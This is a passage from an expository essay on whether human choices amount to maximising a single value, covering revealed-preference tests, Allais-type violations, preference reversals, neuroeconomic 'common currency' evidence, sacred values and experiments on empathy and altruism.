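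### A translation, not a mechanism

When the axioms do hold, the proof derives reward from preference. It *defines* the reward for a step as the utility of that step on its own, and the utility comes from the preferences, so the theorem doesn't show that reward explains preference. The −1 for working with a promise outstanding represents the nurse's preference for keeping her word. It doesn't show that she expects to feel guilty, or that her dopamine neurons would fire less if she stayed on the ward. The theorem is compatible with her brain producing such a signal and learning from it, and also with her never considering the shift once she has promised.

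In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to the words of a language and preferences to their meaning. A reward of 7, like a utility of 7, means nothing by itself. Its meaning comes only from the ranking that it and the other rewards produce, and different sets of rewards can make the same behaviour optimal.

One example is a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours. To stay motivated, she also gives herself a point for each minute she gains on the previous day's time. If she loses no points for getting slower, she can collect them forever by alternating good days with bad ones. If she also takes away a point for each minute she loses, the gains and losses cancel out whenever she returns to an earlier time. A runner with these balanced rewards would then have the same best training plan as one with no daily rewards. We couldn't tell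 from the plan which daily rewards, if any, either runner gave herself.

The form of a goal can still matter to the person who has it. Abel and Ho suggest that eating out less and cooking at home more are nearly the same goal, but the second is easier to plan for because a person can start by thinking of a dish. If so, two people with almost the same preferences could differ in how well they act on them. Abel and Ho leave open which form the goal takes, which a psychologist would want to know.

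Bowling and colleagues also separate their result from psychology when they consider the evidence that people often violate the axioms of expected utility. They argue that expressing a goal is different from the behaviour involved in pursuing it, so a person who chooses inconsistently may still have a goal that satisfies the axioms. With this distinction, inconsistent choices don't refute the reward hypothesis as a claim about goals, but the hypothesis becomes less informative about motivation. If the nurse's choices don't fit any reward, anyone who claims that she still has a consistent goal needs evidence other than the theorem.

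## Are people's choices consistent enough to count as maximising?

Economists can test whether a person's purchases fit a utility function without knowing what she likes. They only have to assume that she prefers more of a good to less.

### The test and the efficiency index

Suppose the nurse spends £10 a week on tinned food. In the first week tomatoes cost £1 a tin and beans £2, and she buys five tins of beans. In the second week the shop swaps the prices, and she buys five tins of tomatoes.

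In the first week, five tins of tomatoes would have cost only £5. She could have had those and two tins of beans for £9, but she took the five tins of beans. If she was maximising a utility function that rises with both goods, then

*u*(5 beans) ≥ *u*(5 tomatoes and 2 beans) > *u*(5 tomatoes).

The second week gives the reverse:

*u*(5 tomatoes) ≥ *u*(5 beans and 2 tomatoes) > *u*(5 beans).

No function satisfies both lines. A circle like this can also run through many purchases. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of purchases fits some continuous utility function that rises with every good if and only if the purchases contain no such circle.

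Hardly anyone passes this test over dozens of choices, so Afriat also proposed an index of how badly a person fails. We count a purchase as better than another bundle only if that bundle would have cost less than some fraction *e* of what the person spent. The index is the largest *e* that leaves no circle. The nurse's index is 0.5 because the other bundle cost half as much each time. We can say she wasted up to half her budget. If the other bundle had cost £9.50 each time, her index would be 0.95. One inconsistent pair among fifty purchases can determine the index, so a low score does not mean that most of a person's choices were poor.

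### How people score

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave the test to a broad sample of 1,182 Dutch adults. Each made 25 decisions about how to divide a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one, picked at random, would pay out. The price of a point in each account changed between decisions. The average index was 0.881, compared with 0.659 for simulated participants who chose at random. Among the real participants, 22.8% had no violations, and 45.2% scored above 0.95, a common but arbitrary pass mark.

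The score seems to measure something real about how people decide, not just noise. Households whose financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more wealth, even after the researchers adjusted for income and education. This doesn't show that consistency made them richer.

However, people can score highly without choosing sensibly. Someone who puts every point in the first account scores a perfect 1, even when points in the second account are cheaper and just as likely to pay out. To detect this, Choi and colleagues added a copy of each choice with the two accounts swapped, and tested the combined list. The average score fell to 0.733, partly because a longer list gives more chances for circles to occur.

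A person can score highly without doing any maximising in her head. Someone who follows the simple rule of spending half her budget on each account scores 1, because her choices maximise the product of the two amounts even though she never multiplies them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, found signs of such rules among 302 Chinese shoppers. About a quarter of them kept to the middle options when two accounts had similar prices. Of that quarter, 45% did the same when dividing money between themselves and a stranger, compared with 20% of the other shoppers.

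### In the supermarket

Chen and colleagues also gave 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain 22 decisions like the Dutch ones, and then examined two years of the customers' monthly spending on meat and vegetables. The average consistency index was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the shop, but the customers' scores in the two settings were uncorrelated.

The good average score in the supermarket may also reflect habit more than maximising. Someone who divides her money in much the same way every month will score well almost whatever the prices are. Chen and colleagues therefore shuffled each person's spending shares among her own budgets and tested whether her real choices scored better than at least 95% of the shuffled ones. In the experiment, 77% of people passed, but only 23% did in the supermarket.

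*Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (Crawford and Pless, 2026) reports the lowest figures, using barcode-level data on the daily purchases of 1,664 Danish households. The average index was 0.51, which would mean that households wasted almost half their budgets. Earlier studies of grocery data, which added up purchases by month, had reported 0.97 and 0.99.

People probably don't waste that much. A shop's records show a product's price only on days when the household buys it, so 98% of the prices were missing, and Crawford and Pless filled them in by drawing at random from other days. The score also doesn't account for food already at home. If the nurse has a cupboard full of beans in the second week, buying tomatoes at £2 is sensible, but she still scores 0.5. Crawford and Pless point out that a violation could be a mistake or a change in preferences, and that we can't tell which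 from purchases alone.

They answer that if the scores were an artefact of the data, the scores would not vary with people's feelings. Households that reported more stress or more money worries scored slightly higher, perhaps because worried people pay closer attention to prices. This is a reason to take the differences between households seriously, but it doesn't show that the average score is right.

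### The Allais choices

A person can pass Afriat's test and still not maximise *expected* utility, which also requires the independence axiom. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised two choices to show that reasonable people violate this axiom. We can describe the choices using a lottery with 100 tickets and prizes in millions of francs.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
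|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people choose A over B because A makes them rich for certain, and then D over C because an 11% chance feels much like a 10% chance and the prize is five times as large. But tickets 12–100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. If we ignore those tickets, the two choices are identical. Anyone who maximises expected utility and prefers A to B must therefore prefer C to D.

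In one experiment with the original choices and imaginary money, 43.6% of 236 people chose A and D, and only 6.8% chose B and C. If people were making random slips, we might expect the two patterns to be about equally common.

In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) reviewed 81 experiments and called the effect fragile. It tends to appear when the prizes are huge and hypothetical, and when the middle prize is close to the top one. It tends to reverse when the riskier option splits the extra probability equally between the best and worst outcomes. An earlier version of the review describes a laboratory study with small real prizes in which only 6 of 74 people violated the independence axiom in either direction. The researchers suggest that people violate the axiom less often when the problem is presented in a way that is easier to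 think about.

This is good evidence against treating the Allais pattern as a general law of choice. It is weaker evidence that people maximise expected utility when the stakes are high, because nobody in an experiment with small prizes has to give up a guaranteed fortune.

Allais's choices are also compatible with maximising something else, because a complete and transitive ranking can put A above B and D above C. Economists have designed many utility functions that do this. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) tested how much this flexibility helps. Californian students each made 50 decisions, with three equally likely accounts instead of two.

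| What the choices have to fit | Students who scored above 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Any utility function that rises with every account | 63.1% |
| One that also never ranks a plainly worse gamble higher | 28.0% |
| Expected utility | 16.1% |

Most of the students who failed expected utility had already failed one of the weaker requirements, so dropping independence would make the theory fit only a few more people. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) report a version of the experiment in which 154 participants did not know all the probabilities. They were about as consistent as participants who did know them, and 13% had no violations. More flexible models helped more in this version, with half the participants scoring above 0.9 on the better of two such models, compared with 28.6% on expected utility.

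### Choosing and naming a price

In these experiments, people always answer the same kind of question. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that their answers can change when the question does. They used pairs of bets such as these:

- The safe bet has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The long shot has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

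The safe bet and the long shot are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of the 173 students did this for every pair in which they chose the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that poor incentives or confusion caused the reversals, but they persisted despite the economists' attempts to eliminate them.

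Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $6. If those prices match what each bet is worth to her, her preferences are circular, because she prefers the safe bet to the long shot, likes the long shot as much as $6, prefers $6 to $4, and likes $4 as much as the safe bet.

The circle disappears if one of her prices is wrong. When people have to answer in dollars, they may start from the dollars they could win and not adjust enough for the chance of losing. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman concluded in 1990 that overpricing the long shot explained most reversals, and that truly circular preferences explained few. Most reversals are therefore compatible with transitive preferences, but two standard ways of measuring a preference still give different answers, and we need some reason to trust one over the other.

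### Prices from arbitrary numbers

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked a class of business students to turn the last two digits of their social security numbers into dollars and say whether they would buy various products at that price. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product. The fifth of the class with the highest digits would pay $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest digits would pay only $16. Yet nearly everybody would pay more for the keyboard than for a trackball. So each student's prices were in a sensible order, but their level seemed to depend on an irrelevant number.

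*On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* later repeated the procedure and found very weak effects on the prices of goods and none on the prices of lotteries. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies and noted that the early ones found strong effects and the later ones weaker, less consistent effects. Arbitrary numbers probably do influence some prices, but the gap between $16 and $56 is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

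### Do people prefer in circles?

In 1969, Tversky tested directly for circular preferences. He showed people a series of gambles in which the prize fell slightly each time the chance of winning rose slightly. When choosing between neighbouring gambles, some participants ignored the small difference in chances and took the larger prize. When choosing between the first and last gambles, they took the better chance of winning. Their preferences were therefore circular, because they preferred each gamble to the next one in the series but the last to the first.

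The dispute is about how to test for circular preferences when people often choose differently on facing the same pair again. Tversky looked at majority choices. If someone usually picks *a* over *b* and *b* over *c*, he expected her usually to pick *a* over *c*. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) reply in *Transitivity of Preferences* that someone can fail this test without ever having a circular preference. Suppose a nurse's ranking of three ways to spend an evening varies with her mood, and she has each of the rankings *abc*, *bca* and *cab* (best first) a third of the time. She will pick *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, and *c* over *a* two-thirds of the time each, even though none of her rankings is circular.

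| Her ranking, best first | Visit or shift? | Shift or home? | Home or visit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit, shift, home | Visit | Shift | Visit |
| Shift, home, visit | Shift | Shift | Home |
| Home, visit, shift | Visit | Home | Home |

Suppose a person chooses a visit over a work shift two times in three, the shift over staying home two times in three, and staying home over the visit two times in three. Her most frequent choices form a cycle, even though she follows a transitive ranking each time, because her ranking varies between choices.

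Some patterns of choice would rule this explanation out. Each transitive ranking agrees with at most two of those three majorities, so under any mixture of such rankings the three proportions add up to at most 2, as they do here. If she followed each majority 80% of the time, they would add up to 2.4, and no mixture could produce her choices. Regenwetter and colleagues found that the data from many of the studies designed to find circles fit transitive preferences.

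Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, objects to Regenwetter and colleagues' model of choice, which assumes that a person draws a ranking at random every time she chooses. His alternative allows for steady preferences and occasional errors. But *Risky Decision Making* (2016) lists two of Birnbaum's own studies among the attempts that did not reproduce Tversky's pattern. In *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, however, Ranyard, Taylor and colleagues reviewed six replications and found many people whose majority choices were circular, as Tversky predicted. Regenwetter and colleagues can explain circular majorities without circular preferences, so the evidence for circular preferences remains weak.

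### Preferences made on the spot

Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference when they need one, rather than consulting a ranking they already have, and that the question affects which considerations they use. If the nurse's manager asks how much she would want for giving up an evening with her father, she thinks about money, but if he asks whether she would rather give up the evening or keep it, she may think about her promise.

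The idea fits the price reversals well, especially because most go in the same direction. It is less convincing for familiar choices. The economist Charles Plott suggested that people *discover* their preferences through practice, and Chen and colleagues found some support for this. Their participants' consistency scores rose from 0.967 in the first half of the decisions to 0.981 in the second, and frequent shoppers were more consistent in the supermarket. But people who settle on a rule and repeat it would also become more consistent, whether or not they had a preference to discover.

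### Making good use of limited thought

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths interpret many inconsistencies as a sensible way to save effort. In their theory of resource rationality, a good way of deciding is one that maximises

expected utility of the resulting choice − cost of the thinking.

Anchoring is one of their main examples. A student who has just considered paying $70 for a keyboard lowers that figure in steps until another step isn't worth the effort, which leaves her estimate too high, while a student who starts at $10 ends up with one that is too low. More thought would have brought both estimates closer to what the keyboard is worth to them, but perhaps not by enough to justify the effort.

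No choice can refute the claim that people maximise once the effort of thinking is counted, if a theorist may decide how much effort the thinking took after seeing what somebody chose. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies here too, since the effort of thinking is one more part of the planner that an observer can adjust to fit the choice.

A particular model can fail, though, if it specifies in advance how much people lose by thinking longer. The model of anchoring predicts that people will adjust further when accuracy pays better and less when time is more valuable. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues found both effects in experiments on estimation. Grether and Plott's result is harder to reconcile with maximising, because paying people according to their decisions did not eliminate price reversals. A defender can say that a few dollars were not worth much thought, but then she has to predict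 that reversals will become rarer as the stakes rise, and accept the result if they don't.

The student could have learned from experience when to stop thinking, so she need not calculate how much thought is worthwhile. But the explanation does require the keyboard to have a true value to her. Otherwise her first answer could not be too high, and further thought could not improve it. Lichtenstein and Slovic doubt that people always have such a value in mind. To show that she does, we would need her answers from different starting points to converge as she thinks longer, and to reach the same figure whether she is choosing or naming a price.

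## Does the brain compare everything on one scale?

Someone who chooses inconsistently might still have a single scale of value and misread it. Many neuroscientists think people do have one. According to the common-currency hypothesis, the brain gives every option a number for how good it expects the option to be, uses the same units for money, food and company, and picks the option with the highest number. The numbers have to measure how much better one option is than another, because the nurse could not work out from a ranking alone how much extra pay would make up for a missed visit.

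Comparing things without a common scale looks unwieldy. Someone who cares about 20 kinds of thing could store an exchange rate for every pair, but she would need 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 rates. With a common scale she needs only 20 values, and if her father falls ill and visiting him starts to matter more, she changes one value instead of 19 rates. In *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making*, Sripada calls this kind of reasoning the "How else?" argument. A common scale would be useful for this reason, but the brain might manage with rougher methods that store neither rates nor values.

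### Cells that follow value

The best-known evidence comes from a 2006 study in which Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad let monkeys choose between two juices in varying amounts. If a monkey is equally likely to take one drop of juice A or three drops of juice B, a drop of A is worth about three drops of B to that monkey. The researchers recorded from single cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes. Some cells' firing varied with the value of a juice on offer, and others' with the value of the juice the monkey chose. The firing did not depend on which side a juice appeared on or how the monkey had to move to get it. WashU Medicine describes the discovery as the first concrete evidence for a calculation that economists had proposed in the eighteenth century.

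A year later the same researchers reported that some of these cells respond to an option the same way whatever the alternative is. Harvard University's *Transitivity the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics* (2007) links these cells to transitive preferences, because an option whose value doesn't depend on the alternatives also keeps its place in the ranking.

The signals also change as an animal gets tired of a reward. In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021) let monkeys choose between bundles of two rewards. One reward lost its appeal faster than the other, and the monkeys' choices shifted accordingly, as did the responses of cells in the orbitofrontal cortex.

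Recordings alone can't show that an animal uses these signals to choose. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) used light to switch off the corresponding area in mice that were choosing between juices. The mice's choices became more variable, and the relative values of the juices shifted erratically. This is strong evidence that the area matters for such choices. But the mice were only comparing drinks, whereas a common currency is supposed to make it possible to compare very different goods.

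### One region, many kinds of goods

Studies of people cover a wider range of goods. *The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013) combined 206 brain-imaging studies, with 3,857 participants in total, who had received money, drinks, pictures, social feedback and other things. In 200 of the studies, some part of the brain was more active for better outcomes. In 56% of these, that activity included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is low in the middle of the front of the brain. Another 77 sets of results showed activity that rose for *worse* outcomes, and only 16% of those included this region.

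Looking at both gains and losses helps separate value from importance. A region that responds to anything important should be more active for large gains and large losses than for small ones. The anterior insula, deep in the side of the brain, showed this pattern. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the front of the ventral striatum mostly responded to better outcomes, whether money or basic rewards such as food, both when people chose and when they received something.

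Other studies have found similar results. *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* reports that activity in one part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex varied with the value people put on money, trinkets and snacks. *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* reports that activity there varied with people's preferences across four kinds of goods, even when the researchers left out any one kind.

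So one region responds to the value of many kinds of goods, but it may not represent them all on the same scale. A scanner averages over so many neurons that neighbouring but separate cells for food and money could look like a single signal. The region's activity may also reflect something other than value. Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack (2017), in *A Coordinate-Based Meta-Analysis of Overlaps in Regional Specialization and Functional Connectivity*, analysed 466 experiments and found considerable overlap between the areas that track value and the default mode network, a group of regions that become more active when people have no task to do.

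### Could people choose without values?

Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), accept that the brain can calculate values when it has to but doubt that it usually does. They point out that many supposed value cells respond to an option differently depending on the alternative. In a 1999 experiment, cells responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly when it was worse. Such cells may only be registering a preference the brain has already formed in some other way.

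A defender can answer that the cells are adjusting to the range of values on offer. Suppose a cell can fire up to 20 times a second. If offers go up to 2 drops of juice, each drop can add 10 to its firing rate, but if they go up to 10 drops, each can add only 2. If nothing corrected for this, a monkey would overvalue whichever juice came in the narrower range. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that changing the range does not change monkeys' preferences, so some later step apparently corrects for the adjustment, and the brain could still recover a stable value from these cells.

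This doesn't answer another objection from Hayden and Niv. Most experiments use only a few options, and most cells in the orbitofrontal cortex show no relationship to value. If the cells only identified the options, some would still, by chance, fire most for the best option and least for the worst. Attention, arousal and movement planning also tend to increase with value, and experimenters can't control for all of them.

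People may also be able to choose without assigning values to their options. Someone who is very thirsty can choose an orange over a car without working out what either is worth. Hayden and Niv suggest that people often learn directly what to do. Suppose four buttons give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner that stores values ends up with those four numbers. A learner that only strengthens actions with better results than expected could end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It gets as much juice as the first learner but has no record that the second button is better than the first.

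They cite an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues in which people seem to have learned like this. Participants learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of another two lost less often. They then had to choose between the worse option from the winning pair and the better option from the losing pair. People tended to choose the second, even though it sometimes brought a loss and the first sometimes brought a reward. This makes sense if they had learned to avoid the first and take the second. They might instead have learned each option's value relative to the other in its pair, but then the values from the two pairs were not on one scale.

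### A separate scale for each goal

*Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* offers another alternative, in which each comparison depends on a "covering value" that the person's current goal may supply. In Walasek and Brown's example, a university is choosing between two job candidates. One has an h-index of 62 (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work) and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. The university should choose the first if it wants a researcher and the second if it wants a teacher. Walasek and Brown think that if it wants both, there is no further scale on which to weigh 22 points of h-index against 3 points of teaching.

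The university could still choose on one goal alone or count how many goals each candidate wins on. Counting can produce circular preferences, as in this ranking of three flats.

| | Flat 1 | Flat 2 | Flat 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Rent | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Size | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

Someone who chooses between two flats by counting the features on which each is better can end up with circular preferences. If flat 1 beats flat 2 on location and size, flat 2 beats flat 3 on location and rent, and flat 3 beats flat 1 on rent and size, they will prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. Walasek and Brown think this way of choosing helps to explain why people are inconsistent. But experiments designed to find circular preferences have produced little firm evidence of them, so people probably don't often choose by counting.

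The psychologist Jonathan Baron raised a more basic objection using the case of a pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection. She would readily accept a treatment that raised her risk of miscarriage by 1 in 100,000, which suggests that she can weigh one danger against the other. Walasek and Brown reply that she might be following a simple rule, such as dealing with the most serious danger first. That could explain her choice here, but she would presumably hesitate if the risk of miscarriage were much higher. Weighing explains this easily, whereas the rule would need a threshold for when to stop applying it.

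### Habits and reflexes

Some actions, such as the nurse's absent-minded trip to her father's old address, don't seem to involve any comparison. If she picks up a hot pan, she drops it before she can consider that her dinner is in it. Psychologists call this kind of automatic approach and avoidance Pavlovian responses, and sometimes explain them by rules that link a situation directly to an action.

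Sripada allows for exceptions like these. He claims only that the common currency applies very broadly, and accepts that the view is false wherever people turn out to choose by such rules. Reflexes are therefore not much of a threat to his version. It would be more serious if people also made important decisions without a common scale.

### Values that people refuse to sell

Sacred values are ones that people resist trading for other things, especially money. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and others have linked violations of such values to outrage, which a low offer doesn't usually provoke. If the nurse's promise were sacred to her in this sense, her manager's offer of double pay might offend rather than tempt her.

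In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) tested what happens in the brain when people consider such values. Forty-three people, 32 of them in a scanner, read statements such as "You are a Pepsi drinker" and "You are willing to kill an innocent human being". They then chose between each of 62 statements and its opposite. Afterwards, for each answer, they could name a price between $1 and $100 for signing a document that contradicted it, or refuse to sell the answer. On average they put 59% of their answers up for sale, and the researchers classed the rest as sacred.

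If sacred values are simply very large values, they should produce the most activity in the brain's value regions. Berns and colleagues found no significant difference in the orbitofrontal cortex between the answers people sold and the sacred ones, which they refused to sell. The sacred answers did produce more activity in two areas that earlier research had linked to judging right and wrong and to recalling rules. When the researchers asked people months later how they had made their choices, people cited right and wrong for 73% of the sacred answers and 28% of the others.

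The auction is weaker evidence that these values have no price. Participants received the average over all their items, so selling one more answer could add at most $100 / 62, or about $1.61. Many people would refuse to sign away their belief in God for that amount even if they didn't think the belief was beyond price. The brain scans are also hard to interpret, because participants were only reading the statements during the scans and did not yet know about the auction. Recalling a rule might be the first step in deciding how bad it would be to break it.

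*Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, a later study, looked at people with more extreme commitments. Supporters of an Al Qaeda associate rated their willingness to fight and die at 6.6 out of 7 for sacred values and 3.8 for other values. They answered faster about the sacred ones, and parts of the brain involved in deliberation were less active. But people also decide quickly when one option is far ahead on a single scale, so their speed doesn't rule out weighing. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* adds that we may learn little about anyone else from samples chosen for their extreme views.

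### Sripada's defence

Sripada accepts much of what the critics say about how people choose, but he thinks a common currency still plays a role. The learner that ends up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0 must have used some measure of success to find the best button. If it also learns about safety and company, it has to add its rewards into one total to tell which actions to strengthen. On his view, such a learner uses a common currency when it learns, even if it doesn't consult one when it acts.

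This is true of the standard algorithms, but only because their designers give them a single reward to maximise. Researchers disagree about whether the brain also adds food, safety and company into one total. Even if it does, the nurse may not be comparing the visit with the shift this evening, because the brain might use that total only in learning.

The brain may also use a common scale to decide which of its own systems to follow. Suppose that planning gives option A a value of 12 and option B a value of 4, while a learned routine favours B without giving it a value. A value of 12 can't be compared with a tendency to do B, but a person can learn how accurate planning and routine have each been and how much time and effort each takes, then follow whichever is more worthwhile. Wouter Kool and colleagues found that people planned more when correct answers earned larger rewards, but only in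 tasks where planning improved their results. This is good evidence that people weigh the benefits of planning against the time and effort it takes.

Sripada explains people's use of shortcuts in the same way. The nurse might choose a flat by location alone because she has learned that this usually works well enough. He concedes that she would then not be choosing directly by the flats' overall value. This makes the hypothesis more plausible but weaker, because a scale for choosing between *methods* doesn't have to compare a visit with a shift.

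His last point concerns inconsistent choices. Suppose a university is equally likely to hire a strong researcher or a strong teacher, and then a second researcher much like the first applies. In experiments like this, the new option takes support mainly from the option it resembles. Walasek and Brown say a common scale should fix how much teaching a given amount of research is worth, so adding a candidate shouldn't change how the first two compare. They think context changes which goal matters.

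Sripada answers with a model in which each candidate builds up a score as attention moves between the candidates' qualities. If attention favours teaching half the time, the teacher wins 50% of the time and the two researchers win about 25% each. The scores are on one scale, but they depend on where attention happens to fall and on who else has applied. People who choose like this optimise in the mechanistic sense, although no fixed utility function describes their choices.

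### What would settle the question

Hayden and Niv propose a test of whether cells represent amounts of value. If two pictures each signal 0.1 ml of juice, showing them together should produce the same response as showing a single picture that signals 0.2 ml. Cells that only identify the pictures would not be expected to respond this way. Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had done this test when they wrote. A version with different kinds of goods would be even more informative. If a monkey would swap some food and juice for a certain amount of water, the cells should respond equally to the food and juice together and to the water.

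Hayden and Niv also suggest changing people's preferences without changing what the options are worth. For example, researchers can train people to respond to pictures of certain snacks without rewarding the responses. Activity in value regions changes along with the preferences, which they count against the idea that these regions represent economic value. But a defender of that idea can say the training made the snacks more valuable to those people, so this test needs a measure of value that doesn't depend on their choices.

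Walasek and Brown predict that the effects of adding another option will disappear if an experimenter tells people which goal to use. That would not distinguish their theory from Sripada's, because in his model too, if everyone attends only to teaching, the teacher wins whether one researcher applies or two. A better test would have people consider several goals and check whether their exchange rates between those goals agree. On a common scale, if the nurse would give up an hour of free time either for £20 or to avoid ten minutes of pain, she should be willing to pay roughly £20 to avoid the pain. With a separate scale for each goal, the rates need not match. People do badly at trades of this kind, and how much they will pay for pain relief depends strongly on how much money they have available. But a common scale that people read unreliably could also produce mismatches, so the size of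 the errors matters.

The most useful experiment on promises would vary the pay offered. If the nurse is weighing the money against her promise, she should take longer to refuse as the pay approaches the amount that would change her mind, and her brain's value signals for the shift should rise. If she rules out the shift because of her promise before she values it, offering £500 instead of £100 should make little difference to her response time or to those signals.

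## Do people care about others and about duty for their own sake?

How quickly the nurse turns down extra pay may show whether she weighs it against her promise, but not why the promise matters to her. She may want her father to have company, or she may want to avoid an evening of guilt. If people only ever help others for private rewards such as avoiding guilt, optimisation unifies their motives by reducing care and duty to means to a single end. If people sometimes help for other reasons, they may still compare everything on one scale, but that scale has to cover several ultimate ends.

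The psychologist Daniel Batson has spent decades testing whether anyone cares about another person as an ultimate end. His empathy-altruism hypothesis holds that empathic concern, or sympathy for someone in need, makes people want to help for that person's own sake. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009), he quotes La Rochefoucauld's opposing view that even the most disinterested love is a kind of bargain.

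Egoists can accept that sympathetic people help more. When someone asked Thomas Hobbes why he had given money to a beggar, he said that relieving the man's distress also relieved his own at seeing it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism*.

### Taking a stranger's electric shocks

Batson, Duncan and colleagues tested Hobbes's explanation in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981). Forty-four women watched another student, Elaine, appear to receive electric shocks while doing a task. They believed the video was live, but Elaine was an actor on tape. After two trials, she explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked each observer whether she would take Elaine's place.

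To vary sympathy, the researchers gave half the observers a questionnaire that made Elaine's values and interests look much like their own, and gave the rest one that made her look very different. They also varied how easy it was to escape. Some observers could go home if they refused, while others would have to watch eight more trials.

If people help only to end their own distress, they should leave when it is easy to, however sympathetic they feel. If sympathy makes them want Elaine to be all right, leaving does not get them what they want, so sympathetic observers should help whether or not it is easy to leave. Both hypotheses predict that *unsympathetic* observers will mostly leave when it is easy.

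| Observers who offered to take the shocks | Elaine seemed different | Elaine seemed similar |
|---|---|---|
| Free to leave | 18% | 91% |
| Had to keep watching | 64% | 82% |

The results fit Batson's prediction well, although each group had only eleven women, so the 18% is two people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the pattern recurred in further experiments. But when the researchers described the shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful", sympathetic participants also tended to leave if they could. Batson had expected this, because someone can want to help Elaine for her own sake and want even more to avoid severe pain. That is reasonable, but it means that self-interest can outweigh altruism in his sense.

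### What else might the helper want?

An observer might still be distressed after leaving the room. If the nurse left her father in pain, she would probably think about him all evening, and sympathetic observers may have expected to keep thinking about Elaine. Stocks and colleagues (2009) therefore varied how easily participants expected to stop thinking about the person in need. Even when participants expected this to be easy, those who felt more sympathy helped more.

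Fultz and colleagues (1986) tested whether people help because they fear disapproval. Students read notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student, and could then volunteer to spend time with her. The researchers asked some students to imagine Janet's feelings and others to read the notes objectively. Some students believed that nobody would know if they refused. Those who had imagined Janet's feelings offered more time even when their answer was secret. A later replication attempt found no clear effect of the instructions or the secrecy, but its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. According to the encyclopedia's entry, secrecy also would not reassure someone who believes that God punishes people for ignoring those in need.

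Sympathetic people might also help others in order to cheer themselves up. In 1987 Robert Cialdini and colleagues gave participants a placebo and told some of them that it would hold their mood steady for a while, so that they would not expect helping to improve it. Those participants helped less, even if they felt sympathetic. But David Schroeder, John Dovidio and colleagues told participants a similar story in 1988 and found more support for Batson. In a 1989 study, Batson and colleagues told some participants to expect something that would improve their mood whether or not they helped. Sympathetic participants who expected this boost helped about as much as those who did not, although they did not need to help in order to feel better.

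People might instead help for the satisfaction of having done it themselves. If so, they should be disappointed when the problem goes away without them. In 1988 Batson and colleagues led participants to expect a chance to spare someone electric shocks, then told some of them that the person would not be getting the shocks after all. Among participants who felt sympathy for the person, those who heard this news were about as pleased as those who had helped. They seem to have cared more about what happened to the person than about their own part in it.

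### Seeing oneself in someone else

*Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (Cialdini, Brown and colleagues, 1997) criticises Batson for testing egoistic motives one at a time. An experiment that rules out guilt may leave sadness as a motive, and vice versa. The objection is fair, but an egoist who relies on it has to say which motive was at work in each experiment.

Their own explanation is that people help those in whom they see part of themselves. They asked 90 students to imagine that a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative had been evicted. The students said how much help they would give, from none to a rent-free home, and rated their sympathy. They also chose one of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles to represent the relationship, and rated the extent to which they would use the word "we" for themselves and the other person. The researchers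 combined the last two answers into a measure of "oneness".

Sympathy predicted helping until the researchers took oneness into account. Oneness alone then accounted for 30% of the variation in helping, and sympathy for only 0.4%. They found much the same when they asked about looking after orphaned children or helping someone make a phone call.

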